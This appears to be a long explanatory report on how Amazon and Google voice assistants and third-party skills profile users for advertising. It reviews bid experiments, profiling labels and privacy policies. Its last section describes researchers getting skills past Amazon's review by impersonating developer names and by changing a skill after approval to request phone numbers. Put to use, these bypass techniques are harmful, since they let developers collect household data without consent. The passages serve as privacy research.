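When the skills had been installed but not yet run, Amazon listed interests only for the health and fitness persona, in electronics and in DIY and tools. After the speakers ran the skills, Amazon listed fashion, beauty and personal care, and video entertainment for the fashion persona. For the smart home persona, it listed electronics, DIY and tools, and home and kitchen. When the team asked again about three weeks later, Amazon had dropped electronics from the smart home persona's interests and added pet supplies.

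The fashion label is the most convincing of these. The account was created only for the experiment, and its Echo had run only fashion skills. Visits to Amazon's web pages for those skills can't easily explain the label, because the program had already visited the pages to install the skills and no label had appeared. Amazon evidently used the Echo's interaction data. The other labels are less convincing, because power tools for a fitness enthusiast and pet supplies for a smart home aren't obvious matches.

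Amazon returned no interests for the other six personas. In the second round after use, it also sent no interest file for the health and fitness persona, and asking a third time didn't produce one. Amazon may have inferred no interests, or inferred some and not disclosed them.

### What advertisers bid

Before the speakers ran any skills, bids for the interest personas and the control did not discernibly differ. Afterwards, all nine interest personas had higher median and mean bids than the control, whose median was 0.030 and mean 0.153. The ratios below divide each persona's figure by the control's.

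| Persona | Median bid | Ratio to control | Mean bid | Ratio to control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.156 | 5.2 | 0.223 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| Religion | 0.120 | 4.0 | 0.323 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Connected car | 0.099 | 3.3 | 0.267 | 1.7 | 0.026 |
| Dating | 0.099 | 3.3 | 0.198 | 1.3 | 0.030 |
| Navigation | 0.099 | 3.3 | 0.255 | 1.7 | 0.015 |
| Fashion | 0.090 | 3.0 | 0.403 | 2.6 | 0.040 |
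| Smart home | 0.071 | 2.4 | 0.218 | 1.4 | 0.225 |
| Wine and drinks | 0.065 | 2.2 | 0.313 | 2.0 | 0.225 |
| Health and fitness | 0.057 | 1.9 | 0.310 | 2.0 | 0.225 |

The p-values come from a test that ranks all the bids for a persona and the control together and checks whether the persona's bids tend to rank higher, so a few huge bids can't decide the result. The researchers adjusted the p-values upwards because making nine comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. For six personas, the adjusted values stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even for pets, where the effect was largest, a random bid would beat a random bid for the control only about 71% of the time. For health and fitness, the figure is about 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

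The most widely repeated figure is "30 times". UC Davis' *Study Shows Alexa Invades Privacy, Collects User Data for Ad-Targeting* (2023), for example, described personas that received bids up to 30 times higher than the baseline. The figure compares the highest bids for the health and fitness persona with the control's mean, which would put the peak at about $4.60 per thousand views, or less than half a cent a view. The control's highest bid would have been the fair comparison, because almost any set of bids has a maximum far above its mean, but the paper doesn't report it. The control must have attracted some large bids too, since its mean was five times its median. The evidence of any difference from the control was also weakest for health and fitness. A typical increase was two to five times by the median, or 1.3 to 2.6 times by the mean.

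Advertisers bid more for everyone before Christmas, so the team compared the last three rounds before the skills ran with the first three rounds after. The control's mean bid fell by 57%, from 0.539 to 0.232. Seven of the interest personas fell by less, with religion ending up level with the control, and only wine and health rose. The season should have affected all ten accounts alike, so this still suggests that using the skills had an effect, though for most personas it showed up as a smaller drop in bids.

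The study also had only one control account. If something unrelated had lowered the bids for that account in January, all nine personas would have looked more valuable by comparison. The statistical test can't rule this out, because it treats every bid as independent even though all the control's bids came from one browser and one account. A few more control accounts would have made the result much stronger.

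The researchers also ended the first phase after six rounds because they saw no personalisation, but extended the second to 25 because they saw some. The first phase therefore produced much less data, so their finding that installing a skill alone changes nothing is weaker than it looks.

In the earlier version, Iqbal and colleagues also compared the Echo personas with three accounts that used no Echo, each of which had visited 50 websites about health, science or computers. Bids for the Echo personas differed significantly from bids for these accounts in one of 27 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers concluded that using a speaker and browsing the web led to similar amounts of targeting. This result counts against the idea that advertisers value Echo data above the browsing data they already have, though it doesn't prove that there is no difference.

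### Which advertisements appeared

The browsers collected 20,210 advertisements after the skills ran, too many to examine by hand. So Iqbal and colleagues looked only at the ones they thought most likely to be personalised: 79 from companies whose skills the persona had used, and 255 from Amazon. They counted an advertisement as personalised if it appeared for only one persona and matched the type of skill that persona had used.

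None of the 79 advertisements passed the test. Ford, for example, advertised to the connected car persona, which had used a Ford skill, but also to other personas. The health persona, which had used skills about air quality and essential oils, was the only one to see Amazon's advertisements for a dehumidifier (seven times) and essential oils (once). The smart home persona, which had used a Dyson skill, saw Amazon's advertisements for a Dyson vacuum cleaner and its accessories once each.

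In total, ten of the 255 advertisements matched the persona that saw them. Another 32 appeared for only one persona but had no visible connection with it. Only the religion persona saw advertisements for a Kindle (14 times) and a Wi-Fi router (12 times). If chance or an unknown campaign could produce these, it could also have produced the dehumidifier advertisement. The bids and inferred interests are better evidence of targeting than the advertisements.

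The earlier version also included an analysis of advertisements on the speakers, which isn't in the published paper. Iqbal and colleagues recorded 54 hours of Amazon Music, Spotify and Pandora across the fashion, connected car and control accounts, and found 289 advertisements. On Pandora, advertisements for the clothing retailers Burlington and Kohl's appeared much more often for the fashion persona. On Spotify, the connected car persona received only about a fifth as many advertisements as either of the others. The researchers called these findings preliminary, and one speaker per persona is too few for a firm conclusion.

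### Did Amazon pass the data on?

The claim that Amazon shares Echo data with advertisers rests largely on cookie syncing. An advertising company recognises a browser by an identifier it has stored there in a small file called a cookie. Browsers send a cookie only to the company that set it, so two companies may know the same visitor by different identifiers, such as "123" and "xyz", without being able to tell that they refer to the same person.

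To sync their IDs for a visitor, the first company makes the browser load something from the second company's address, with the first company's ID, "123", in the request. The second company receives "123" along with its own ID, "xyz", and stores the match. The two companies can then combine what they know about that visitor directly between their servers, where outsiders can't observe the exchange.

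Iqbal and colleagues saw 41 companies sync their cookies with Amazon, and saw those companies sync with 247 others. They didn't see Amazon sync its cookies with anyone, so the identifiers they observed went to Amazon, not from it. *The Verge*'s report on the study, which Podnews reproduced, reversed the direction when it described Echo data going to as many as 41 advertising partners.

A synced cookie also contains an identifier but no record of what anyone asked Alexa. The researchers checked older data from ordinary web browsing and found that Amazon's syncing followed the same pattern. Syncing on these websites is a normal part of web advertising and would presumably have happened without an Echo. It could let companies share Echo data later, but it isn't evidence that they did.

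The team looked for such evidence by comparing bids from Amazon's partners, the 41 companies that synced with it, with bids from companies that hadn't synced. If the partners had learned about the personas, they should have bid more. Their median bid was higher for six of the nine interest personas, and at least three times as high for pets, religion and wine.

The control account is the better test because it had no skill use for anyone to learn about. The partners' mean bid was also three times the others' on that account, at 0.203 against 0.066, so Amazon's partners may simply bid more for everybody.

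The medians support the opposite conclusion, but one of them must be a misprint. The paper gives the non-partners' median bid for the control as 0.352. If half of those bids were 0.352 or more, their mean could not be as low as 0.066. The correct median is probably at least 0.030, since that was the median for all the control's bids and the partners' own median was lower, at 0.025. In that case, the partners typically bid less than others for the control and more for most of the interest personas, as one would expect if data were shared with them. The means and medians conflict, and the paper reports no significance test for this comparison, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

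There is better evidence that Amazon was involved somehow. The navigation persona's speaker contacted only Amazon, yet advertisers' bids for that persona were significantly higher than for the control. The skill makers had few other ways to reach that persona's browser. Some had the account's email address, but the team had used it to log in only to Amazon. Iqbal and colleagues' conclusion that Amazon plays "a crucial, if not a sole, role" in the higher bids seems right.

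Amazon can target advertisements without giving anyone a list of users' requests, because it can choose the audience itself. However, Amazon acknowledges in its customer notice, *Interest-Based Ads*, that when someone clicks on a targeted advertisement, the advertiser may assume that they belong to the group it was aimed at, such as new parents.

Skills that carry advertising link Echo data to advertisers more directly, through an advertising ID that Amazon gives their makers. According to Amazon's *About Alexa Advertising ID*, updated in May 2024, Alexa attaches the ID to every request it sends to such a skill, and the maker can use it to build an advertising profile of any customer who hasn't opted out. Monitoring traffic at the router would not have revealed this either.

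### What the skills' makers disclosed

A skill's privacy policy is the first place to check where it sends data. Of the 450 skills, 214 linked to a policy, and 188 of the links worked. Of those 188 policies, 129 never mention Alexa or Amazon. Most of the policies the researchers read applied to all of a company's products in general.

Iqbal and colleagues then used a program called PoliCheck to find statements in the policies about who receives data and check them against the organisations that the speaker contacted. They rated a disclosure as clear if the policy named the organisation and as vague if it used a phrase such as "third parties". The results for traffic to Amazon, which every working skill produced, were as follows.

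| Disclosure that data goes to Amazon | Skills |
|---|---|
| Clear | 10 |
| Vague | 136 |
| None, despite a policy | 42 |
| No policy available | 258 |

The "vague" group is defined generously. It includes the Harmony skill's policy, which mentions sending data to "an analytics tool" without naming the tool's owner. Disclosure was no better for the 32 skills whose traffic went beyond Amazon. Only ten of them had a policy, and only six of those disclosed any outside recipient, even vaguely. Two skills, Garmin and YouVersion, named a recipient clearly, and in both cases it was the skill's own maker.

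A customer might reasonably guess that an Alexa skill sends data to Amazon, so leaving Amazon out of a skill's privacy policy matters less than leaving out Podtrac or Megaphone. When Iqbal and colleagues used PoliCheck to analyze Amazon's privacy policy alongside each skill's own, they found at least a vague disclosure for every type of data they had recorded. An easy fix, linking to Amazon's policy, would have formally supplied much of the missing disclosure, though hardly anyone would have followed the link.

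### How Amazon responded

Before the study, Amazon had told journalists that it did "not use voice recordings to target ads". According to Axios' *Lawsuit claims Amazon using Alexa to target ads at customers* (2022), it had given such denials to NBC and *The New York Times*, among others.

When an earlier version of the paper appeared in April 2022, Amazon confirmed part of it. Spokesperson Lauren Raemhild told *The Verge* that if a customer asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may inform the ads they see on Amazon and elsewhere. In comments carried by Podnews, Raemhild also said that many of the study's conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation" and that Amazon does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks.

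Amazon's old and new statements can both be true, because a recording of someone ordering paper towels is different from the record that they ordered them. Amazon insisted on this distinction in a court filing quoted by Search Engine Land's *Alexa users claim Amazon is using voice recordings to target ads*, objecting to the phrase "voice data" but agreeing that it sometimes uses "transaction data resulting from Alexa interactions" for advertising. Iqbal and colleagues had argued that many users would find the difference meaningless. An owner who hears that Amazon doesn't use voice recordings for advertising would probably conclude, wrongly, that what they say to Alexa doesn't affect the ads they see.

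Still, the researchers weakened their original claim that Amazon "processes voice data to infer user interests". In the published version, they refer to interaction data instead and accept that Amazon doesn't directly use recordings to target advertisements. Their evidence supports no stronger claim, because the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the sound of a request from the effect of a record that somebody had opened a fashion skill.

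Raemhild's denial that Amazon shares requests with advertising networks is consistent with what the team observed, but no outsider has been able to check it.

Iqbal and colleagues found no mention of advertising in Amazon's Alexa privacy pages, and they report that Amazon added a disclosure after learning of their work. The old versions they cite date from September and October 2022, so Amazon made the change months after their first draft and after two customers had sued over the practice in June. Either the research or the lawsuit could have prompted it.

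The new disclosure goes further than the 2022 statement by adding a second example, in which a customer asks for recipe ideas and then sees advertisements for cooking utensils. The customer doesn't buy anything or play a song, so a question alone can be enough to influence the advertisements. But customers have to find the right page to learn this, because Amazon doesn't mention advertising in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, where it answers nine common questions. It does explain there that after customers delete recordings and transcripts, it may keep other records of their requests, such as the products they searched for.

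The courts objected less than the researchers did to the old wording. MediaPost's *Amazon Defeats Claims Over Alexa Ad Targeting* quoted Judge Barbara Rothstein, who dismissed the customers' lawsuit because the use of voice data for advertising was "contemplated in the applicable policies". Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Lawsuit Over Advertising Use of Alexa Recordings* (2024) reported that an appeals court agreed in May 2024. The judges asked whether Amazon's general privacy terms allowed the practice, whereas the researchers had looked for a plain statement of it where Echo owners would look. The terms could well have allowed a practice that few owners knew about.

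### Does the result still apply?

The bids are almost five years old and come from the older Alexa. The speakers ran skills from a fixed script and cut most conversations short. Iqbal and colleagues expect that fuller conversations would lead to more profiling, which is plausible but untested. Unlike the personas, real owners also shop, search and watch videos, often through the same Amazon account, so the Echo may contribute little to the advertisements they see compared with Amazon's other data about them.

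No independent team seems to have repeated the bidding experiment on either the older Alexa or Alexa+. Later work by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues studied the profiling but not the bids. Iqbal and colleagues have published their code and data, so another group could repeat the experiment with several control accounts. To test Alexa+, the group would need to replace the scripted skill phrases with the longer conversations that Alexa+ encourages.

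## Do the assistants build profiles of their users?

Amazon and Google both build profiles of their users, and the profiles are cruder than many people would expect. Amazon records which kinds of product a customer seems interested in. Google labels people by traits such as income, home ownership and parenthood. Many of these labels are wrong, and Google starts assigning them before people have asked its assistant anything. Nobody has found a profile built from Siri requests, but researchers have had very little evidence to examine.

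The main evidence comes from Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. They used data disclosed by the providers to directly examine profiling labels, the categories a provider attaches to an account, such as "renter" or "interested in fashion". The earlier Echo advertising experiment had relied heavily on advertisers' bids.

### How the researchers got themselves profiled

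According to *Your voice assistant is profiling you*, a Northeastern University article about the work, the researchers took categories that Google uses, such as relationship status and income bracket, and wrote questions that should make the right label obvious. They recorded themselves asking the questions, then played the recordings to the assistants repeatedly.

Each persona had an account with a new email address and phone number, so no real person's history could affect the result. Experiments used about 21 queries on average. The researchers then obtained each account's data and compared its labels with the invented persona. They also ran experiments on the web to find out whether talking to an assistant reveals more than typing does.

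Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Alexa on smart speakers, but Google Assistant and Siri on iPhones. Google's labels are tied to the account, not the phone, so the Google results probably also apply to a Nest speaker on the same account, but that is an assumption.

### Google guesses first

Of 200 Google accounts that nobody had used, 195 already had labels describing the user as a homeowner and not a parent. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that unused accounts also came with labels such as "in a relationship", a moderate or high income, and a large employer.

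These labels look like defaults. The university's article describes them as seemingly random, but 195 out of 200 is much too consistent for that. Google may assume that a new user resembles a typical one, or it may prefer guessing to leaving a label blank. The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Default labels make it harder to judge how much Google learns from what people say. About two thirds of American households own their home, so Google could label everyone a homeowner and be right about most of them. If a homeowner persona asks about mortgages and still has the "homeowner" label a month later, the questions may have made no difference. A renter persona is a better test, because Google would have to change the default label to get it right.

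At the start of a renter test, the account has no history, and Google has almost certainly labeled its owner a homeowner. The researchers play recorded questions to Google Assistant, which turns them into text. The homeowner label would probably still be there a few days later, since Google took about 18 days on average to assign a new one. Google should then label the owner a renter, and it did so in 80% of the renter tests.

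Because of the delay, a person who asks Google Assistant about flats for rent and finds no change in their ad settings at the weekend has learned very little about whether the assistant builds a profile of them.

Google did nearly as well with married personas, at 70%, but only 10% for people "in a relationship" and 0% for several other labels. The 10% is puzzling because Choffnes said Google attaches that same label to unused accounts. Perhaps Google replaced it once the questions started. Choffnes also said that the team often failed to get a label even when its questions should have made the answer "glaringly obvious".

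Google labeled users more accurately from their web use than from their voice use. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give an average accuracy of 63% for the web and 48% for voice, but the web average covers seven labels and the voice average covers only five of them. Over all seven labels, voice accuracy is 34%, which means it was close to zero for the other two. Google was therefore nearly twice as likely to get a label right from web use.

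One possible reason is that a browser gives Google more information, such as which search result a person clicked on. The finding still counts against the idea that voice is an especially rich source for Google's advertising categories. Someone who covers the speaker's microphone but searches for the same things on a laptop does little to limit Google's advertising profile of them.

*From Speech to Data* (2024) provides some independent support for this finding. Its experiments also compared Google's advertising categories before and after voice use, and in several instances up to five of the eight changed. Five was the largest change, so it shouldn't be read as typical, and a changed label may still be wrong. Still, the result fits with the renter results in showing that Google uses what people say to its assistant to revise its profiles of them.

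### Alexa pays attention to shopping

Alexa was much more predictable. General questions produced no labels, while commands involving products, such as adding an item to a shopping list, led to the correct label in every test, after about 7.7 days on average.

A shopping list is fairly private, and adding an item to it is a long way from buying it. If the same pattern holds for nappies, a household that put them on its list on a Monday could be in an audience for baby products by the following Tuesday, even if it never bought any from Amazon. Choffnes told Northeastern University that people who ask Alexa about products will also see recommendations on Amazon's website based on those requests, and that customers can check this for themselves.

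This seems at first to conflict with the Echo advertising experiment. Its personas ran skills and kept no shopping lists, yet Amazon inferred interests in fashion, electronics and home improvement for some of them. Why would opening a skill affect a user's profile when asking a question doesn't?

The most likely explanation is that Amazon sorts skills into categories in its own store, so running 50 fashion skills leaves a record similar to that of browsing one department. Shopping list entries also relate to products Amazon sells, while a question about the height of a mountain does not. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and Amazon may also have changed its system between the two sets of experiments.

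The Echo team saw advertisers' behaviour change but had to infer the reason. Reading Amazon's labels gives the reason, because they name the interest, but doesn't show who acts on it. Both methods indicate that Amazon turns interaction data into product interests and that customers can see at least some of these in their own files.

The two experiments differ in how reliably they found profiling. Amazon disclosed interests for only three of the nine personas in the Echo experiment, while shopping commands got a perfect score in the later one. The higher score isn't surprising, because a command to add a particular product is a much clearer signal than a session with a dating skill. Amazon may still have learned something about the other six personas without disclosing it.

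### Why the real profile may be larger

A disclosed label shows that a provider has drawn that conclusion about a user, but the provider may have drawn others. Of the six Echo personas that attracted significantly higher bids from advertisers, five had no interests listed in the files that Amazon sent. Someone in the advertising business seems to have known something about those accounts that wasn't in Amazon's files.

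Companies can use data about a customer without creating a label that the customer can download. A company can select an audience from the raw history of requests when it needs one, and never save the result as a category. It can also keep product recommendations and advertising interests in separate systems, and count only the advertising interests as "advertising data" when someone asks for it. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether the company does either.

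Amazon's own example, in which recipe requests lead to advertisements for cooking utensils, is hard to reconcile with the label tests. A recipe request seems more like a general question than a shopping command, and general questions produced no labels in the experiments. Amazon may treat recipes as a special case because they are so close to groceries, or it may use some requests without recording an interest, but the absence of a label doesn't show which.

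The same problem affects any test of an opt-out, including Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' tests of the tools that the providers offer for limiting profiling. Researchers can check whether a label disappears or stops changing after someone changes a setting, but not whether the provider has deleted the conclusion or only stopped showing it.

The presence of a label also doesn't show how Google uses it, if at all. Northeastern University noted that it is unclear whether Google targets advertisements with the guesses it attaches to new accounts. Google might keep a label but ignore it until it has better evidence.

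When the researchers asked Apple for the data on their Siri accounts, the company insisted that it had none, so they had nothing to test. "We can't say that they are not doing profiling," Choffnes said. That is logically correct, but it may be a little hard on Apple. If Apple really does keep Siri transcripts apart from customers' accounts, it would have trouble finding one person's requests, whether to hand them over or to build a profile from them. Apple's reply is consistent with that separation, but also with Apple having left data out.

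### When the label is wrong

Choffnes suggested that inaccurate labels could benefit users, because companies are then "not necessarily targeting you in ways that you may not want". Advertisers who pay Google to reach homeowners would lose out if they reached tenants instead. A person who dislikes profiling might indeed be happy for Google to mislabel them as a homeowner who works for a large company.

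But advertisers also use such categories to exclude people from seeing an offer. Suppose a housing association wants to tell tenants about cheaper flats and asks Google to show its advertisement to renters. A tenant with the default "homeowner" label might never see it. Someone on a low income whose account has a high-income label could also miss a charity's advertisement for help with heating bills. Neither would know they had missed anything.

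A label that is accurate when a company assigns it can also become painful later. Someone who adds baby clothes to a list and then loses the pregnancy may keep seeing advertisements for prams until the label changes. On a shared speaker, the label may go to the account of someone who didn't ask for the item.

The experiments used invented people and measured accuracy, so none of these harms appears in them. The harms are still reasons not to treat a 0% score as a privacy success.

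### What a voice gives away besides the words

The labels in these experiments could all have come from a transcript, but a recording also carries some information about the speaker in pitch, pace, hoarseness and breathing. Researchers have had some success at estimating age, mood and certain illnesses from recorded speech, though these estimates may be less reliable in a noisy kitchen.

The science magazine Nautilus described a new measure of how much a single voice clip reveals, based on both the words and features such as pitch. The measure's inventors say it is the first that can be applied to any one recording. A measure like this could help people understand the risk of using speech software, but it covers what a listener could learn rather than what Amazon or Google has chosen to find out.

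Patents are even weaker evidence. In October 2018, Amazon obtained a US patent for working out a user's physical and emotional state from their voice. In one of its examples, a user coughs and sniffles while talking to the assistant, which suggests a recipe for chicken soup and then offers to order cough drops. But companies patent many things they never build, and there is no evidence that Amazon put this one into Alexa.

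Amazon's Halo wristband, a separate product launched in 2020, could judge the wearer's mood by rating how positive and energetic their voice sounded. Customers had to turn the feature on, and Amazon discontinued Halo in 2023. So the company has had the technology and been willing to use it, at least with customers who opted in.

Some home devices already pick up sounds related to health. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside screen with a speaker, has a feature called Sleep Sensing that can listen for coughing and snoring and is off by default. The sound stays on the device, but a record that somebody coughed or snored goes to Google, which says it doesn't use sleep data to personalise ads. Google also warns that the device may attribute another person's snoring to the user. Some Amazon Echo speakers can also listen for coughs or snores and respond by running a routine, such as switching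 something on. Amazon says no audio leaves the speaker in that case.

Recognizing a user's voice doesn't require guessing their age or health, though the two are easily confused. When Alexa greets someone by name, Amazon has compared their voice with one it already knows. Google gives children filtered answers in much the same way, by matching a voice that a parent has registered.

Google says that it keeps audio recordings from its home devices separate from advertising and uses only the text of Assistant requests to infer users' interests. If it keeps to that, telling the Assistant "I've got a terrible cough" can affect the ads a user sees, but the hoarseness of their voice can't.

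Amazon's terms give it more freedom to use customer data. The *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) includes a customer's voice and "sensory data" from the device among the "Alexa Interactions" that Amazon uses to provide, personalise and improve its services. Amazon advises customers who don't want it to use sensitive personal data not to share such data with Alexa. Customers can follow this advice by not mentioning a diagnosis, for example, but they can't make a spoken request without sharing their voice.

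That permission is not proof of use. The label experiments couldn't have detected such use, because they weren't set up to compare voices. In a fairly simple variation, researchers could play the same shopping list to two new accounts, using a 25-year-old's voice for one and a 75-year-old's for the other, and compare the labels after a few weeks. If the labels still differed when the test was repeated, the words couldn't be the reason.

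### What happens to conversations with Alexa+

All these experiments tested the older assistants. The only evidence for Alexa+ and Gemini for Home comes from policies and a few public remarks, and Amazon and Google take noticeably different positions.

| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|
| Can requests influence ads? | Yes, under the same general rules as the older Alexa | Google says no |
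| Can the company train AI models on them? | Yes | Yes, while Home History is on |
| Do people review samples? | Yes | Yes, though audio only with separate consent |

Alexa+ builds a profile of each user as part of the service Amazon sells. Amazon says Alexa can base its recommendations on a customer's order history, the songs they have played and the topics they have discussed. A customer who wants Alexa to remember that they're vegetarian presumably approves of this. But Amazon hasn't ruled out using the same conversations for advertising, and its examples of interest-based ads apply to Alexa as a whole.

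Amazon says in its notice on interest-based ads that outside firms may also supply it with demographic information from online and offline sources under a pseudonym. It says it doesn't use names or email addresses on their own to choose these ads, but this isn't much of a restriction because an account number works just as well for recognising a returning customer.

Customers can turn off interest-based ads from Amazon on Alexa, but they will still get other ads and "personalized recommendations". The setting also doesn't cover other Amazon services that they use through Alexa. For example, the ads between songs when an Echo plays Amazon Music have a separate setting. Customers could easily turn off the first setting and believe that it covered everything.

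Amazon seems likely to put more advertising into Alexa+. In Straight Arrow News' *Amazon's CEO says ads could soon be coming to Alexa+ conversations*, CEO Andy Jassy said that longer conversations would create opportunities for ads to help people discover things and to serve "as a lever to drive revenue".

Amazon tells advertisers that sponsored ads appear in conversations with Alexa for Shopping, an assistant in its online store that is related to Alexa+, and that existing campaigns can run there without extra setup. The company therefore has the advertisers and the format ready for sponsored answers in spoken conversations at home, though this doesn't prove that it places them there.

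Training is separate from advertising, and a customer who avoids one may still contribute to the other. Amazon uses interactions with Alexa to train its machine learning models, partly to help them handle different accents and noisy rooms. Its human reviewers may now judge whether a reply was "properly personalized" as well as whether Alexa heard the question correctly. To judge personalization, a reviewer would probably need to know something about the customer.

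Amazon lets customers manage how it uses their voice recordings to improve its services. It doesn't say that this setting covers transcripts, so the setting may not keep customers' words out of training. If a customer tells Alexa that something went wrong, or clicks the thumbs-down icon, Amazon keeps a copy of the relevant transcript to improve its services, even if the customer later deletes the original.

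### What happens to conversations with Gemini for Home

Google promises not to use Gemini for Home interactions to show ads, which is a change from the older Assistant. Under the older rules, Google says, adjusting a Nest thermostat by hand doesn't affect the ads a person sees, but saying "Hey Google, set my temperature to 70 degrees" may.

Google treats promotion of its own products separately from ad personalisation. It says it may use people's thermostat readings to promote an energy-saving programme to them, which most people would call advertising.

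On training, Google is about as permissive as Amazon, but its Home History setting is a clearer switch. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, customers who leave it on can change the storage period to 3 or 36 months, or turn off automatic deletion. If they turn Home History off, Google says it still holds activity for a day and uses it to run the service, keep it secure and deal with feedback. The setting is off by default for teenagers, and younger children and guests can't turn it on.

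If the setting is on and a sound resembling "Hey Google" activates the speaker, Google may use the transcript of whatever followed to reduce accidental activations for everyone. This is sensible, but it requires using remarks that people didn't intend for the assistant.

Human reviewers may also read interactions with Gemini for Home. Google says it removes identifying details and doesn't show reviewers audio or video unless the user has separately agreed. It still asks people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is harder to follow in a living room than when typing into a chatbot, because the microphone may stay on for a follow-up question and the next person to speak may not know that.

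No outside team seems to have tested whether Google keeps its promise about ads, and the promise could change. BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* cites an *Adweek* report on plans to bring ads to Gemini, though that report wasn't specifically about the home assistant. Google has said that it will tell customers if it changes how it uses information from their homes.

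## What do third-party skills and other apps in the home collect?

Companies other than Amazon and Google can also learn about a household through its smart speaker. Skill makers can collect a customer's name, phone number, email address and location, sometimes without using Amazon's permission screen. Phone apps can find out which devices are in a home, even if nobody there has ever opened a skill. Researchers have observed both kinds of collection, but have far less evidence of what companies do with the data.

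### Three ways for a skill to get personal data

A pizza chain's skill, for example, can request permission to see the address on a customer's Amazon account so the chain knows where to deliver. The Alexa app lists the information requested, and Amazon shares it only if the customer agrees. Skills can also request permission to access names, email addresses, phone numbers, locations, shopping lists and other data. For nearly all of these permissions, the skill must link to a privacy policy.

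The chain can instead use account linking. The Alexa app sends the customer to the chain's own website to log in or register, which connects the two accounts. Amazon's permissions don't limit what the chain can ask for on that site.

The simplest way for the chain to get a customer's address is to have Alexa ask for it. Amazon converts the answer into text and passes it to the chain. The customer never sees a permission screen, and because the chain hasn't requested a permission, it doesn't need a privacy policy.

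People who answer a skill's question may not know who is asking, because Alexa uses the same voice for Amazon's own features and for other companies' skills. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) makes this point in reply to the objection that anyone who answers has agreed to share the information. The reply is convincing if most people don't realise that outside companies make skills, as *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found.

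### How many skills use each route?

Few Alexa skills request permissions. For *SkillVet*, Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues (2021) collected 199,295 listings from Alexa's stores in 11 countries in July 2020. The listings covered 112,029 different skills, since many skills appeared in several stores. Only 2,608 skills (2.3%) requested any permission, and most of those requested just one.

A US hospital group had a skill that let staff report COVID-19 symptoms. It requested much more: their name, email address, mobile number, location and postcode. The web version of the same questionnaire didn't request a location or postcode, so it is hard to see why the skill needed them.

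Account linking was twice as common, with 5,230 skills using it. Edu and colleagues linked accounts by hand for 70 of these, chosen at random, and 65 asked for personal data outside Amazon's permission system. Skills often have a good reason to ask, as a taxi company has to know who its passengers are. It is harder to justify a request by GCSE Revision, a skill that helps British pupils prepare for science exams. It already had permission to see the account's full name and email address, and it asked for a home address during linking. Edu and colleagues point out that its maker could work out a child's surname, match it to their test results and send advertisements to their home, though they don't report that it did so.

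Skills that ask for personal data aloud are the hardest to count, because Amazon doesn't list the questions a skill will ask. Lentzsch and colleagues searched the descriptions of skills in the US store for phrases such as "your phone number", read the matches and tried the 358 skills most likely to ask for such data. They found 166 that asked aloud for data that Amazon protects with a permission. Of these, 76 asked for a location, 65 for a name, 33 for a phone number and 4 for an email address, and some asked for more than one. Of the 166 skills, 99 had no privacy policy.

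That is 166 skills in a store of 58,725, but the true number must be higher, because the search missed any skill whose description didn't mention the question, and 113 of the skills the researchers tried didn't work. Edu and colleagues talked to 100 random skills that used neither permissions nor account linking, and three asked for personal information. If that rate held for all such skills in the 11 countries, about 3,000 would ask for it, though with a sample this small the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 650 to 8,900.

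Lentzsch and colleagues think the skills they found asking these questions are likely benign, although they couldn't see what the developers did with the answers. They also found an insurance quote skill that asked for a date of birth and gender but had no privacy policy. Amazon has no permission for either piece of information, so a more careful permission system wouldn't have caught the skill.

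Edu and colleagues describe a skill called Praise Me, which asked for the user's name and then complimented them. It had a rating of 4.8 out of 5, but its privacy policy link led to a pornographic website. A good rating is evidently weak evidence that anyone has checked a skill carefully.

### Do skill makers disclose what they collect?

Two studies compared the permissions that skills requested with their privacy policies. Edu and colleagues examined 1,758 skills from five English-speaking countries and found that 43% disclosed only some or none of the data they requested. In a similar check of 1,124 skills from the US store, Lentzsch and colleagues found incomplete disclosure in only 23.3%.

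The main reason for the difference is probably how they scored vague wording. If a company wrote in its policy only that it collects "personally identifiable information", Edu and colleagues counted the disclosure as partial. The software that Lentzsch and colleagues used could accept a broad term if it covered the data in question. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to whether a policy mentions the data at all, and the higher one to whether a customer could learn from the policy what the skill collects.

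Edu and colleagues report that 442 skills disclosed nothing relevant, but elsewhere in the paper they describe two separate groups that together contain at least 522 such skills. The combined 43% could still be right if they counted some of these skills as making partial disclosures.

Carelessness explains some of the failures. Lentzsch and colleagues traced 74 missing disclosures in 46 skills to two ready-made privacy policy templates, one of which never specified which types of data a company collects. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) traced some problems to code that developers had copied from Amazon's own examples. A developer who copies a template may not intend to misuse a customer's address, but the customer still can't find out what happens to it.

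Skills for children were especially unlikely to link to a privacy policy. Lentzsch and colleagues found that only 13.6% of those in the US store did, compared with 28.5% of all skills there. Amazon didn't require a policy just because a skill was for children. Many of these skills may collect no data, but most of them gave parents no policy to check.

### How well do Amazon and Google check skills?

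Both companies set rules for skills and reviewed each skill before publication. *SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Cheng and colleagues tested these reviews in 2020, skills that broke the rules easily passed at both companies.

Lentzsch and colleagues found further gaps in Amazon's review of skills. They published skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, though Amazon stopped them when they tried Philips. They also built a trip planner and changed it to ask for a phone number after Amazon had approved it. Amazon didn't review the skill again, because the skill's code ran separately from the parts Amazon had checked. These tests show what a dishonest developer could have done, but the researchers collected no data from users, and they removed the skills that could have invaded anyone's privacy as soon as Amazon had certified them.

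A customer can also open the wrong skill by accident, because Amazon lets several skills share a name and since 2017 has enabled skills automatically when someone says the right phrase. The US store had 81 skills that could be opened with the phrase "space facts". Lentzsch and colleagues published two skills with the same name, one of which asked users what country they lived in. When they said the name from three new accounts, Alexa opened the one that asked the question every time.

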